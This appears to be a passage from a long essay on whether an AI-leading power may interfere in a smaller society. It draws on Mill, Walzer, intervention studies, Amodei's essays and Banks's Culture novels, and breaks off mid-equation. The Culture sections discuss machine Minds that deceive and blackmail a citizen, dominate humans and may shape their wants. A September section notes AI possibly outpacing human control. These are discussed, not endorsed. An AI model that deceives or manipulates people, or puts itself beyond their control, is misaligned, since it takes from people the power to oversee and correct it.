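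The elders could try to protect their position by warning people that the foreign AI is biased against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this sort of warning on 2,144 Americans who held mistaken views about economics. Participants who read that ChatGPT was biased against their party argued back more, and ChatGPT changed their beliefs 28 per cent less, so most of its effect remained. The warning made people less willing to accept corrections that most economists would endorse, so it works against good advice as well as bad. The elders could ban the AI instead, but then they would be deciding what everyone else may hear, including people who had gone to the AI for arguments against the elders.

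## Selective interference in other societies

If the elders governing a smaller country banned the leading power's AI, the leading power could accept the ban or provide the service by satellite to anyone with a phone. Providing it would be selective interference, because it would override one of the government's decisions and leave the others in place.

Acts of this kind can be open or secret, invited or uninvited, and easy or hard to reverse. They can also protect a people's choice or make it for them. Suppose the smaller country is about to hold a referendum on the elders' authority over marriage.

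| What the leading power does | Open? | Who invited it? | Reversible? | Effect on the people's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the election commission proof of ballot fraud | Yes | The commission | Yes, by a recount | Protects it |
| Pays for the reformers' campaign | No | The reformers | Partly, at a later vote | Tilts it |
| Jams the radios of a militia that is about to massacre a minority | Not at first | The minority | Yes | Keeps the minority alive to take part |
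| Removes the elders and writes a new marriage law | Yes | A few exiles | Hardly | Replaces it |

People can protest against interference that they know about. When secret interference is discovered, people also doubt votes that nobody tampered with. An invitation does less to justify interference than it seems to, because somebody in a divided country will nearly always offer one, and the reformers cannot consent on behalf of the elders' supporters. The satellite service is hard to place in the last column because reformers would say it lets each person choose what to read, while the elders would say the country had already chosen.

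### Mill's argument and his exception for "barbarians"

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill looked for a "definite and rational test" of when one state may intervene in another. He thought outsiders should not usually fight to free a people from its own rulers. In his view, a people shows that it is ready to govern itself by taking risks for its freedom, and the struggle teaches it to defend what it has won. If foreigners do the fighting, the new government will have few supporters willing to make sacrifices for it and will not last.

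This reasoning fails when the tyrant has foreign help, since rebels may then lose however much they want to be free. Mill therefore thought England would have been right to stop Russia from helping Austria crush the Hungarian revolt of 1849. People can also quote his argument without acting on it. When hundreds of thousands of American soldiers were fighting in Vietnam, nearly every American leader said that Vietnamese freedom depended on the Vietnamese themselves, as Walzer (2007) recalls in *Mill's "A Few Words on Non-Intervention"*.

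Mill applied his rule only to nations he considered civilised. In a passage reprinted in 1874 as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he called it "a grave error" to think that the same rules could hold between civilised nations and barbarians. He argued that international rules depend on both sides keeping them, and that barbarians lacked the mind and will to do so. He added that such peoples would probably benefit from being conquered and ruled by foreigners.

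Mill had worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858, for thirty-five years. His essay defended the Company's annexation of the kingdom of Awadh in 1856. He reasoned that British troops had kept its king on the throne, so Britain was responsible for the king's misrule and had a duty to end it. A year after the annexation, Awadh became a centre of the great revolt against British rule. Under Mill's exception, the Company could decide which peoples were unfit to govern themselves, take over their countries and collect their taxes, and nobody in Awadh could appeal against its decision.

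The exception also fits badly with Mill's main argument. If people learn to govern themselves by trying, foreign rule takes away their chance to learn. Mill could answer that a native despot allows no practice either, but that answer would also justify conquering any European country with a long line of tyrants.

Few of a leading power's ministers would agree to live under Mill's rule themselves, even if they believed they had better grounds for applying it than the Victorians because their AI really would be better at medicine, engineering and perhaps moral argument. If the AI later became as superior to the ministers as they think they are to the elders, the rule would let it govern them for their own good. Reciprocity is no better as a test, because the smaller country has little that the leading power needs and no way to punish a broken promise. Their dealings would be one-sided even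 if the elders kept their word every time.

### Walzer's short list

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, kept Mill's presumption against intervention in his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*, without the exception for barbarians. Nardin, in *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect*, sets out the cases in which Walzer thinks force may be justified:

1. A community is trying to break away from a state it regards as alien, and is already fighting a sustained war of its own.
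2. Another foreign state has already intervened in a civil war, and a counter-intervention would restore the local balance.
3. A government is committing crimes that "shock the conscience of mankind", such as massacring its own people, and nothing else will stop it.

Outsiders may intervene to help a breakaway movement only if it passes Mill's test of self-help. Victims of a massacre don't have to pass this test, because a government that slaughters its people cannot claim to represent them and so loses the protection of sovereignty.

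On this view, an intervention can be justified without good motives. Walzer's main example is India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971, and he accepts that humanitarian concern is always one motive among several. Nardin goes further and treats motives as secondary, citing Vietnam's removal of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia even though Vietnam itself had a poor human rights record. So a leading power could be right to stop a massacre in the smaller country even if it acted selfishly, while kind intentions might not justify rewriting that country's marriage law.

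Critics ask why intervention should be limited to atrocities when abuses range down to everyday police brutality. Walzer answers that there is "a chasm, with nastiness on one side and genocide on the other". A rule that allowed force against ordinary abuses would leave no political community free to run its own affairs. The elders' veto over marriages seems to fall on the side of nastiness. But if families used violence to hold young women in marriages they had refused, the case would be closer to an atrocity, because some people would call it enslavement, which Walzer's book puts alongside massacre.

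Walzer's original account also assumed that the rescuers could stop the killing and go home. He later decided that this was too simple. The assumption holds if one tyrant ordered the killing, but in places such as Rwanda and Somalia the causes were deep-rooted hatreds or a collapsed state. Rescuers there might have to stay for years, so an actor that means to interfere only once may end up governing.

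### What past interventions achieved

Mill's claim that freedom won by outsiders does not last is partly empirical, and political scientists have tested something close to it. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Monten and Downes studied seventy cases of foreign-imposed regime change in the twentieth century. Sponsoring elections and other democratic reforms was not enough to make a country democratic. Interveners had little success unless the country was economically developed, had a fairly homogeneous population and had some earlier experience of representative government. According to a Belfer Center summary of their work, weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow but the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

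These results are hard to interpret because interveners do not choose their targets at random. If they mostly overthrow governments that are already weak, those countries had poor prospects anyway, and a simple comparison with other countries makes intervention look worse than it is. Germany and Japan, the usual success stories, can make intervention look better than it is, because they already had the favourable conditions. Some interveners also never wanted democracy, as when the United States helped to overthrow Guatemala's elected president in 1954. Looking separately at cases where the intervener sponsored elections helps with this last problem but leaves a smaller sample.

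The findings only partly support Mill. As he expected, conditions inside the country mattered more than what the foreigners did, but those conditions were wealth, homogeneity and experience, which do not measure how hard the people had fought.

Besides often failing to produce democracy, regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, according to *Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2023), which covers two centuries of cases. One reason Downes gives is that the defeated army may scatter and become an insurgency. Another is that the new leader has to please a foreign patron and a domestic public that want different things. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke) found that regime change also damaged relations between the intervening and target states more often than it improved them. For example, Rwanda and Uganda helped Laurent Kabila take power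 in Congo in 1997, and by the end of the next year they were at war with him.

Interference in elections is much more common. *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (Levin, 2016) counted 117 cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to help one side in another country's election. That is about one in nine of the 938 competitive national elections in the period. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* puts Levin's count since the Second World War at more than 180. The methods included secret campaign funds, forged documents and public threats to cut off aid. After allowing for the previous vote, economic growth and other influences, Levin estimated that an intervention added about three percentage points to the favoured side's vote share.

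That can be enough to change a government. In *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?*, Levin discusses Yugoslavia's 2000 election, in which the United States publicly promised the whole electorate that it would lift sanctions if Slobodan Milosevic lost power. His opponent, Vojislav Kostunica, won outright in the first round with 51.7 per cent of the vote. Levin estimates that without American help the two would have been roughly level, and that Milosevic could then probably have stolen the election.

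Great powers rarely back a hopeless candidate, and candidates who expect to win tend to refuse foreign help because it is embarrassing and comes with obligations. The three-point estimate therefore applies to close races. It would be too high if great powers were good at picking candidates who were about to gain votes anyway, and Levin's controls cannot fully rule that out. The data also omit interventions that nobody discovered.

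Levin found that open interventions worked better than secret ones. This doesn't prove that a leading power would do better by being open, because the two methods may be used in different circumstances. In 1953 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, pressed the Americans to support him publicly. In 1969 the side the Americans helped in Thailand demanded secrecy, saying a leak would destroy it. If interveners act openly mainly where their local ally expects voters to welcome them, open interventions will succeed more often even if openness itself contributes nothing. A three-point swing also doesn't mean that anybody's values have changed.

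Democracy aid is the gentlest of these methods, since it usually pays for things such as training judges, running elections or supporting independent radio. *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson, 2007) examined 165 countries and compared each with its own trend, so that places already becoming democratic did not automatically count as successes for aid. Ten million dollars from the American aid agency USAID raised a country's score by about a quarter of a point on a 13-point scale of political rights and civil liberties. The average country received only $2.3 million a year, which on the same estimate would raise its score by about 0.06 of a point. Spending on human rights did not have the positive effect found for other programmes.

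The effect later shrank. *Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, 2018), a report commissioned by USAID, found that ten million dollars of aid added about 7 points on a different, 100-point scale in 1992–2000, but only 0.3 in 2001–2014. Part of the drop may come from using different spending databases for the two periods. Aid had a larger effect where the United States gave little military and security assistance, and a smaller one where democracy was already in decline. This suggests that the United States put security ahead of democracy in some countries and that donors cannot easily rescue a failing democracy.

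The main difficulty with all aid studies is that donors may choose countries that are about to reform. Finkel and colleagues tested for this in several ways and still found an effect. They could not rule out every unmeasured cause, such as a well-organised opposition that both attracts grants and wins reforms.

In these studies, invited help seems to have worked better than force. But governments tend to use force where gentler methods have failed or have no chance, so much of the gap could come from the difficulty of the cases. It is safer to conclude that outsiders have done best where people inside the country already wanted the change and had institutions to carry it out.

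### Amodei on weakening autocracies from within

On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI that includes selective interference among its remedies. Amodei wants democracies to defend themselves with AI and to let their intelligence services use it to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings.

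Amodei worries that AI could make tyranny permanent. An autocrat needs soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse to carry out cruel orders. Autonomous drones and automated surveillance would remove that check. If he is right, Mill's argument for leaving a people to free itself loses much of its force, because people could badly want freedom and still have no chance of winning it.

Amodei wants limits on how democracies use AI at home. He would use it for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He calls mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a democracy's own people "bright red lines". He thinks democracies need autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, but with safeguards. He fears that a handful of people could otherwise control a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

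The Decoder reads Amodei as accepting the same tools against autocratic adversaries that he rules out at home. His essay is less definite. It does not list what the intelligence services would do, and it suggests that using powerful AI for mass surveillance and mass propaganda should in some cases count as a crime against humanity, with no exemption for democracies acting abroad. In his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that democracies probably did not need to spread propaganda, only to counter it and keep information flowing.

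Some difference between how a state acts at home and abroad is easy to defend. Mass surveillance would weaken the control that citizens of a democracy have over their government through elections, courts and a free press, while people under an autocrat have no such control to lose. States also spy on hostile generals in ways they should never spy on their own opposition. But these reasons justify action against an autocracy's officials, weapons and surveillance systems much better than action against its population. A woman who believes a fabricated video has been deceived wherever she lives. She also has even less control over a foreign intelligence service than its own citizens do, so by Pettit's standard she needs more protection from it.

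The line would therefore be more convincing if it depended on what the interference did to people. Helping dissidents get around censorship or disabling the cameras that track them would give them more room to decide for themselves. Flooding the country with invented scandals would be wrong for the same reason it is wrong at home. A limit that applied only at home would also be fragile, since a government could use the same tools against its own citizens by changing the list of targets. Amodei recognizes this danger and compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system that can turn on the body.

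The case for interfering in the smaller country depends heavily on what counts as an "autocracy". Its elders are unelected, but most of its people approve of them and it threatens no one. Amodei is mainly concerned with autocracies that endanger others, above all China, so his argument gives little reason to interfere in this country. But he also describes a stronger position, that autocracy of any kind becomes unacceptable once powerful AI exists, which could make the elders a target. Amodei's category is better than Mill's because it describes institutions without disparaging the people who live under them, and he says he admires the Chinese people. As with Mill's category, though, the powerful would decide which societies belong in it.

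Even a justified attempt to weaken an autocracy could end badly. The record of regime change gives little reason to expect that democracy would follow, and a nuclear-armed government that feared collapse might take desperate risks. Amodei's first recommendation, to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, might slow AI-enabled repression without anyone manipulating Chinese politics.

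### Whether better prediction would be enough

Many interventions seem to have failed because the interveners knew too little. They misjudged local loyalties, or did not foresee what would happen when the old army dissolved. Amodei imagines AI advising governments on strategy as a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany. Such an adviser would weaken the main practical objection to interference if it could foresee results that human officials miss.

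It might also lead governments to interfere more often. Suppose that of every 100 interventions a leading power considers, 20 would help and 80 would do harm. It carries out the ones its advisers approve, and the advisers are equally good at recognising helpful and harmful interventions.

| Share judged correctly | Interventions considered | Helpful ones carried out | Harmful ones carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
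| 70% | 100 | 14 | 24 |
| 90% | 100 | 18 | 8 |
| 99% | 100 | about 20 | about 1 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 198 | 8 |

Better advice improves the results of each decision. But if success makes the leading power confident enough to consider ten times as many interventions, raising its advisers' accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent would not reduce the number of harmful interventions they let through.

Accuracy of 99 per cent would also be hard to reach or verify. Monten and Downes had only seventy cases to study from a hundred years of regime change, and nobody can rerun them. People change their behaviour when they suspect interference, and a rival with its own AI would try to make the predictions fail. The adviser would also have to predict what its own side would do. For example, after Bismarck was dismissed in 1890, his successors let his treaty with Russia lapse, and Russia soon allied itself with France.

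Some objections to interference depend on its consequences, and accurate predictions could answer those. Michael Doyle's *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention* (2009) emphasises how much the arguments for and against intervention depend on consequences, and calls for better criteria for when an intervention will do more good than harm. An AI might be able to apply such criteria, for instance by telling the leading power whether a new marriage law would last ten years or provoke a revolt within two.

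Accurate prediction could not settle what counts as good. Suppose the AI correctly predicts that ending the elders' veto would mean fewer beaten wives, more divorces and more old people living alone. The leading power and the elders could both accept this prediction and still disagree about whether to end the veto. Walzer's objection also still applies, because he thinks a community may run its own affairs within wide limits, even badly. The interfering civilisation in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels has very good foresight, and its interventions still raise the question of what counts as good.

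Prediction would make domination worse by reducing outsiders' need for local allies. In *Meddling in the Ballot Box*, Levin describes election interference as usually an "inside job", because a great power needs a significant local ally who wants its help. The ally knows what voters will tolerate. This need has been a weak but real check on outsiders, since somebody in the country had to agree. An AI that understood the voters better than their own politicians did could make the ally unnecessary.

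If a state could interfere accurately and with little sacrifice, it would also lose a common excuse for restraint. Nardin thinks a state may refuse to intervene, even where intervention would be morally justified, if it would require great sacrifice or is unlikely to succeed. A leading power that could prevent most injustices abroad with almost no sacrifice would have to explain each refusal. If it has a duty to help whenever it can, its interference will soon stop being selective.

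A power with good foresight could often share its prediction instead of acting on it. If its AI predicted that a smaller country's wells would fail in three years, it could publish the forecast with the evidence and let the people there decide what to do. This would still influence them, and they would need some way to check the evidence. Sharing the prediction would not work if the government was planning a massacre. The leading power could warn the victims, but if they had nowhere to go, it would have to intervene or let them die.

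## A fictional test case: the Culture of Iain M. Banks

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks published ten books between 1987 and 2012 about the Culture, an interstellar civilisation that interferes in weaker societies for what it believes is their own good. The Culture has no poverty, wants nobody's land or labour, and leaves most decisions to machines far more intelligent than people. When a real great power does harm abroad, critics can usually blame greed, fear or ignorance. Banks removed nearly all of the greed and fear and much of the ignorance, so if the Culture's conduct still seems wrong, the fault must lie elsewhere. On the blog Duck of Minerva, the international relations scholar Patrick Jackson wrote in 2013 that the novels show the dilemmas of liberal societies in "ideal-typical purity". Readers disagree about whether the Culture's conduct is right, and *A Political History of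 the Future* (2018), an essay on the whole series, keeps returning to whether we are meant to be on its side.

### Minds, Contact and Special Circumstances

About thirty trillion people live in the Culture, according to Banks's *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). Most of them live on huge artificial rings that orbit stars. Machines too simple to be conscious do the work nobody enjoys. There is no money and no law. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again.

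The AIs that run the ships and habitats are called Minds. They have no practical need of humans, and Banks describes humans' status on a starship as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Citizens vote, and anyone can propose a ballot on anything, but a machine usually carries out the decision. Banks remarks that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to their guests. By Pettit's standard, the Minds dominate the humans aboard, because the votes bind a Mind only while it chooses to honour them.

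The Culture's Contact section studies other civilisations and, where it thinks this would help, changes their course, openly or in secret. Special Circumstances, a smaller group inside Contact, does the spying, sabotage and killing. Heath points out in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) that Contact's approach is the reverse of the Prime Directive in *Star Trek*, which forbids interference in societies that have not yet invented faster-than-light travel. A starship captain who obeyed the Prime Directive would leave the smaller country's elders alone, but would also have to stand by if its government began massacring a minority. In both cases, Contact would ask whether interfering was likely to do more good than harm.

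### How Banks justified interference

Banks explained his reasoning in a 2010 interview, which Roberts (2014) published in the magazine *Strange Horizons*. He said that from the beginning the Culture had to be able to prove, not just assert, that it was generally doing the right thing when it interfered without permission. The proof was always statistical, and Contact has thousands of years of records on cases across the galaxy, evidence that real governments lack.

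Roberts raised the obvious counterexample with Banks, *Look to Windward* (2000), in which Contact secretly tries to end the caste system of a people called the Chelgrians and sets off a civil war that kills billions. Banks answered that nobody gets it right every time. He said that the Culture had at least admitted its mistake, and that the disaster would go into the statistics and make later interventions more cautious.

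A policy can pass this test and still be hard to defend to the people it harms. Suppose Contact intervened in 1,000 societies, saved ten million lives in each of 999, and caused a war in the last that killed five billion people. It would have saved about twice as many people as the war killed. A society that didn't know which outcome it would get might well accept those odds, but Contact worked in secret, so the Chelgrians never had the chance to consider them. Benefits such as the end of a caste system are also harder to measure than lives saved, and in these novels the Culture always decides how much they are worth.

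Banks acknowledged that the Culture benefits from helping others. Its people have everything except the feeling of being useful, which Contact's good works give them. He told Roberts that, at its worst, the Culture is like the lady of the manor taking a basket of bread and sweets to the villagers. He thought this was still better than nothing, and that the Culture had a better excuse than the lady, whose family may have helped make the villagers poor. Even so, people who need to feel useful are likely to conclude that others need their help.

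### The plot against Azad

In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture uses a board game to bring down a cruel empire. The game and the empire are both called Azad. A tournament decides each player's rank, and the winner becomes emperor. The game is so complicated that people's politics show in how they play.

Jernau Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, is bored. A drone that Special Circumstances has apparently expelled tempts him to cheat in a match, records him doing it, and uses the recording to blackmail him into accepting a mission to Azad. He travels for two years and enters the tournament, accompanied by a drone named Flere-Imsaho. He beats a series of powerful officials and finally faces the emperor. When the emperor sees that he is losing, his men let a fire close in on the castle and he tries to kill Gurgeh. Flere-Imsaho deflects the shot, which kills the emperor, and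 the empire falls apart without further intervention. The drone then tells Gurgeh that this was the plan all along, but he never learns that it was also the drone that blackmailed him.

| What the Culture does | To whom | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Shows, through Gurgeh's play, that a side without a rigid hierarchy can win | The empire's elite | Example |
| Lets Gurgeh explain how people live without laws | A senior official | Honest persuasion |
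| Stages the blackmail and hides the purpose of the trip | Gurgeh | Deception and threat |
| Shows him the empire's secret broadcasts of torture when his commitment is flagging | Gurgeh | True information, chosen for its effect |
| Says that it will invade if Gurgeh wins | The emperor | Threat of force |
| Deflects the shot | The emperor | Force, perhaps unintended |

On their own, the first two rows would be hard to object to. Suppose the smaller country chose its elders through an open contest in scriptural debate, and a scholar from the leading power won it fairly. The elders would be humiliated, but nobody would have interfered with them in Pettit's sense. If the leading power had privately told the chief elder that defeat meant occupation, that would be interference.

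According to Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Dario Amodei cites the novel in *Machines of Loving Grace* as showing that the Culture's values are a winning strategy. Those values do win the game, but according to the fan-written site TV Tropes, Special Circumstances expected the emperor to crack once he believed that losing would bring an invasion. The plan relied on his panic and didn't require convincing him or anyone else in Azad that the Culture's way of life was better. Mill would also have wanted to know whether the empire's subjects could keep a freedom they hadn't won for themselves, and the story ends too early to tell.

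### Heath's argument that the Culture copies itself

Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks the Culture's good works can also be described in a way that its citizens don't notice. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. For most of history, a culture spread because it supported institutions that made a society rich or strong. People imitated the Romans because Rome had an empire.
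2. Almost every country has now adopted a market economy and a bureaucratic state. These work tolerably well with American, European or Japanese culture, so usefulness no longer decides which culture spreads.
3. If technology went on to solve every remaining practical problem, cultures would compete only on their power to spread. A chain letter does nothing for the people who copy it, but it gets copied.
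4. People who can be anything and need do nothing have little basis for choosing how to live. One way out is to treat freedom itself as the thing that matters and to bring it to others.
5. The Culture does this through Contact, which helps the "good guys" in other societies to win. The good guys are those who share the Culture's values. For example, Contact opposes "carbon fascists", who think that only human experience has value, and the Culture is run by machines.
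6. Each success makes another society more like the Culture. The need to feel useful therefore drives the Culture to reproduce itself, and rivals without that need spread more slowly.

Heath concludes that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself. People inside the Culture see Contact as making sure that justice prevails, while outsiders see it turning everyone it meets into another copy of the Culture. He compares the Culture to the Borg, the villains in *Star Trek* who absorb other species by force, and says that modern liberal societies are part of the Borg too. In his view, Banks tricks readers into sympathising with the Borg.

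Step 3 is less secure than it looks. A reader who commented on Heath's essay objected that a culture whose members have few children could lose to one whose members have many, however attractive the first is. Banks had already rejected step 6 in his 1994 essay. He said that Contact tries to develop other societies' own potential rather than make miniature Cultures, and that it doesn't generally encourage immigration because that looks too much like colonialism. He thought any self-respecting AI would find a uniform universe dull. Heath can reply that this is only what Contact says about itself. He quotes a character in *Use of Weapons* (1990) who suspects that the Culture simply wants other people to be like it.

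The argument's steps also don't fully support its conclusion. If a doctor teaches villagers to wash their hands and they teach others, the practice reproduces itself, but that is no reason to think that handwashing is useless or that the doctor's real aim is to have it copied. Copying can't be what is wrong with Contact either, because the smaller country's elders do it too, by controlling schools and marriages. The difference is in power, since the leading power could remake the smaller country whatever its people said, while the elders cannot make the leading power's children obey them.

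Heath's argument is a stronger reason to doubt the Culture's confidence that it is helping. If its people need to do good to feel that their lives have a point, they would feel sure they were helping whether or not they were.

### A standing exception

In *Use of Weapons*, a Special Circumstances agent tells a new recruit that the rules are the same for everybody, but her organisation works where the rules break down. He says this might sound like an excuse for bad behaviour. She agrees that it may be no more than that, but says her side at least needs an excuse.

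Boucher and McAvan see in this what the German jurist Carl Schmitt called the state of exception, in which a sovereign suspends the normal rules to meet an emergency and also decides whether there is one. Exceptions are not always sinister. An ambulance driver may go through a red light, but a court can later find that there was no patient in the back. Nobody in Azad can ask for a ruling that the circumstances weren't special. If the leading power promised to deceive the smaller country only when it had to, but was the sole judge of when that was, the promise would give the smaller country very little protection.

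Boucher and McAvan also argue that the novels help technology leaders excuse present harm by pointing to a splendid future. They list Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis among Banks's admirers. But liking a novel is weak evidence of what someone will do, and Boucher and McAvan themselves say the novels' influence is not strictly determinative. Their description of Special Circumstances is harsher than Banks's. They say it tries to set other societies back technologically, while he says Contact wants to help them develop.

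Their reading of *Excession* (1996) is more persuasive. In that novel the Culture meets an object from a far superior civilisation while some of its Minds are entrapping a brutal species called the Affront. The visitor judges the Culture not ready for contact and leaves. It doesn't deceive the Minds for their own good or try to reform them, although it presumably could.

### Whether its people are free

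*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, a 2025 essay on the blog Boris the Brave, argues that the Culture's own citizens are suspiciously alike. Trillions of people from several species could have as many children as they wanted, yet no group has raised an army of clones to spread its beliefs. Special Circumstances has to recruit outsiders when it needs someone ruthless. The essay infers that the Minds manage the population, probably through its genes, and that they keep power by destroying any Mind that goes badly astray. On this reading, the Culture has locked in the values of its first Minds and keeps humans as pampered pets.

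The essay calls itself an "oppositional reading" and refuses on principle to explain anything by the needs of the story. This makes its evidence look stronger than it is, since Banks may have left out clone armies simply because he didn't want to write about them. A reader replied that the citizens do disagree, citing a centuries-long dispute over a giant cable-car system. But Banks's own account includes some of the management. Machines with antisocial personalities must choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile. Nearly all the humans carry altered genes, and they grow up speaking Marain, a language the Minds invented to encourage the right sort of thinking. The critic Alan Jacobs notes in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009) that Gurgeh starts to play "as the Culture" only after he has gone back to speaking Marain. If the Minds shaped what people want,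 the people's contentment is poor evidence that the Minds treat them well.

The best defence of the Culture is that its people can leave. Before its war with the Idirans, a religious empire, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, and much of it, including millions of ships, stayed outside the Culture after the war. Individuals can also emigrate, but they must give up the Culture's technology, and Contact supervises the move so that nobody arrives in a less advanced society with godlike powers. These terms seem fair, and they set the Culture apart from most empires, which fight to keep their provinces.

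Many outsiders would like to join the Culture. Horza, who fights against it in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), has lost count of the people who have told him enviously how much fun it is. Heath thinks sex, drugs and parties attract them, and calls these stupid reasons. That seems too dismissive, because the Culture also offers a life of three or four centuries without hunger or disease, which would appeal to anyone with a sick child.

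Neither fact helps the people Contact interferes with. A citizen who dislikes the Culture can leave, but the emperor's subjects could not leave because they had never joined. Wanting to live in the Culture is also different from wanting it to overthrow your government. The young woman in the smaller country who cannot marry without the elders' consent might gladly emigrate to the leading power and still object if it governed her parents.

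### What an invented case can settle

Banks decided that the Minds were kind, that their statistics were sound, and that Azad would collapse when its emperor died. His choices are not evidence that anyone could build such machines or that real empires collapse that way. The novels are also not a fair sample of the Culture's record. As Jacobs says, Contact dominates the books because stories need conflict, and a thousand quiet successes would make dull reading. The international relations scholar Chris Brown complains in *Chris Brown on The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) that against primitive societies the Minds are practically omnipotent and their agents invulnerable, which rules out many ways an intervention could go wrong.

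An invented case can still refute a general claim, such as the claim that interference is objectionable only because real governments are selfish or poorly informed. Banks's Culture has little or none of either fault, yet it blackmails one of its own citizens and gives the people of Azad no say in the end of their empire. Anyone who thinks these people have a complaint must base it on something other than bad motives or bad information.

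It is unclear how far to trust that reaction, since an author can steer it. Asked whether his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view, Banks told Roberts, "Probably too much." In *The Player of Games*, Banks reveals that the narrator is Flere-Imsaho, so everything readers know about the cruelty of Azad comes from the machine that deceived Gurgeh.

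## Arguments for a benevolent hegemon, and the objections to each

People who want a real-world hegemon argue that the alternatives are worse, though few claim that it would be as kind as the Culture. Without a good hegemon, they say, the world might get a bad one, go without things that only a hegemon will pay for, or be at the mercy of anyone who can build a terrible weapon.

### Somebody will lead, so it should be the least bad candidate

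American AI companies and politicians often make an argument like this:

1. Some country or coalition will gain a lead in AI large enough to set the rules for everyone else.
2. The United States and its allies would use that lead better than the Chinese government, the only other serious candidate.
3. They can secure the lead by trying, and the attempt will not do more harm than the lead does good.
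4. So they should try.

Anthropic made a version of this argument in May 2026, in the paper that proposed a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that such a lead would let democracies get better terms from authoritarian governments, including on AI safety. In a close race, it argues, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also expects a lead to be self-reinforcing, since other countries would rather join the side that is ahead, and each new partner would enlarge the market for American AI.

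By September, Dario Amodei was more worried about the speed of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that as AI does more of the work of building its successors, it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. But he didn't want democracies to fall behind. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei thinks they can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that he wants that lead to be "as large as possible".

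The more of its lead a country uses for extra safety work, the less remains for setting the world's rules. If the United States is 18 months ahead and uses 12 of those months for safety work, it ends up six months ahead, which is close to the tight race Anthropic warned about.

Anthropic has a commercial stake in this argument, and other companies have made similar appeals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that America must win "the AI War". Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took it out the day after attending Trump's inauguration. These commercial interests don't make the argument wrong, and slowing down would cost Anthropic money too, but they are a good reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain.

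### Whether a lead would last

A lead of a year or two is not enough to make anyone a hegemon, because the lead has to last or grow for its holder to end up setting the rules. Anthropic itself says that the competition has no finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

In Tom Davidson's model for Forethought, a lead can widen through economic growth alone, because larger economies grow faster. Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to grow without trading, the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. To pull ahead this way, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output.

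Suppose a bloc with 60 per cent of world output stops trading with everyone else and initially grows by 10 per cent a year. Under Davidson's formula, the rest of the world initially grows by 6.7 per cent a year.

| Year | Bloc's output | Everyone else's output | Bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula makes the bloc's output infinite in year 10, so the dates aren't credible. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

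He thinks the United States could plausibly pass the halfway mark by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. He seems to be multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, since eight times its current share, a quarter, would be twice the world's output. A single company could conceivably do the same, though he thinks this unlikely. If it owned $1 trillion of factories and robots that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world today.

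Copying is the main obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by telling people in, say, Germany how to build robots in German factories. Germans could then use those robots to build more. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many of its companies' most profitable sales. Davidson can imagine such a ban if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies set out to exclude authoritarian countries.

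Outgrowing everyone else is hard to reconcile with benevolence, because a country would have to keep useful technology from people who could have copied it. If the leading power taught the smaller country to make its own medicines and machines, it would give away some of its lead. A lead could also become permanent without further growth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that was temporarily far ahead might claim most of the rest before others could reach space.

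At the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled when an early lead lasts. The model follows a leader and a follower over twenty years. Leaving out computer hardware and the leader's initial head start, its core has two equations, in which *x* is the gap in the quality of their AI and *z* is the gap in how widely they use it:

yearly change in *x* = *ax* + *bz*

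yearly change in *z* = *cx* + *dz*

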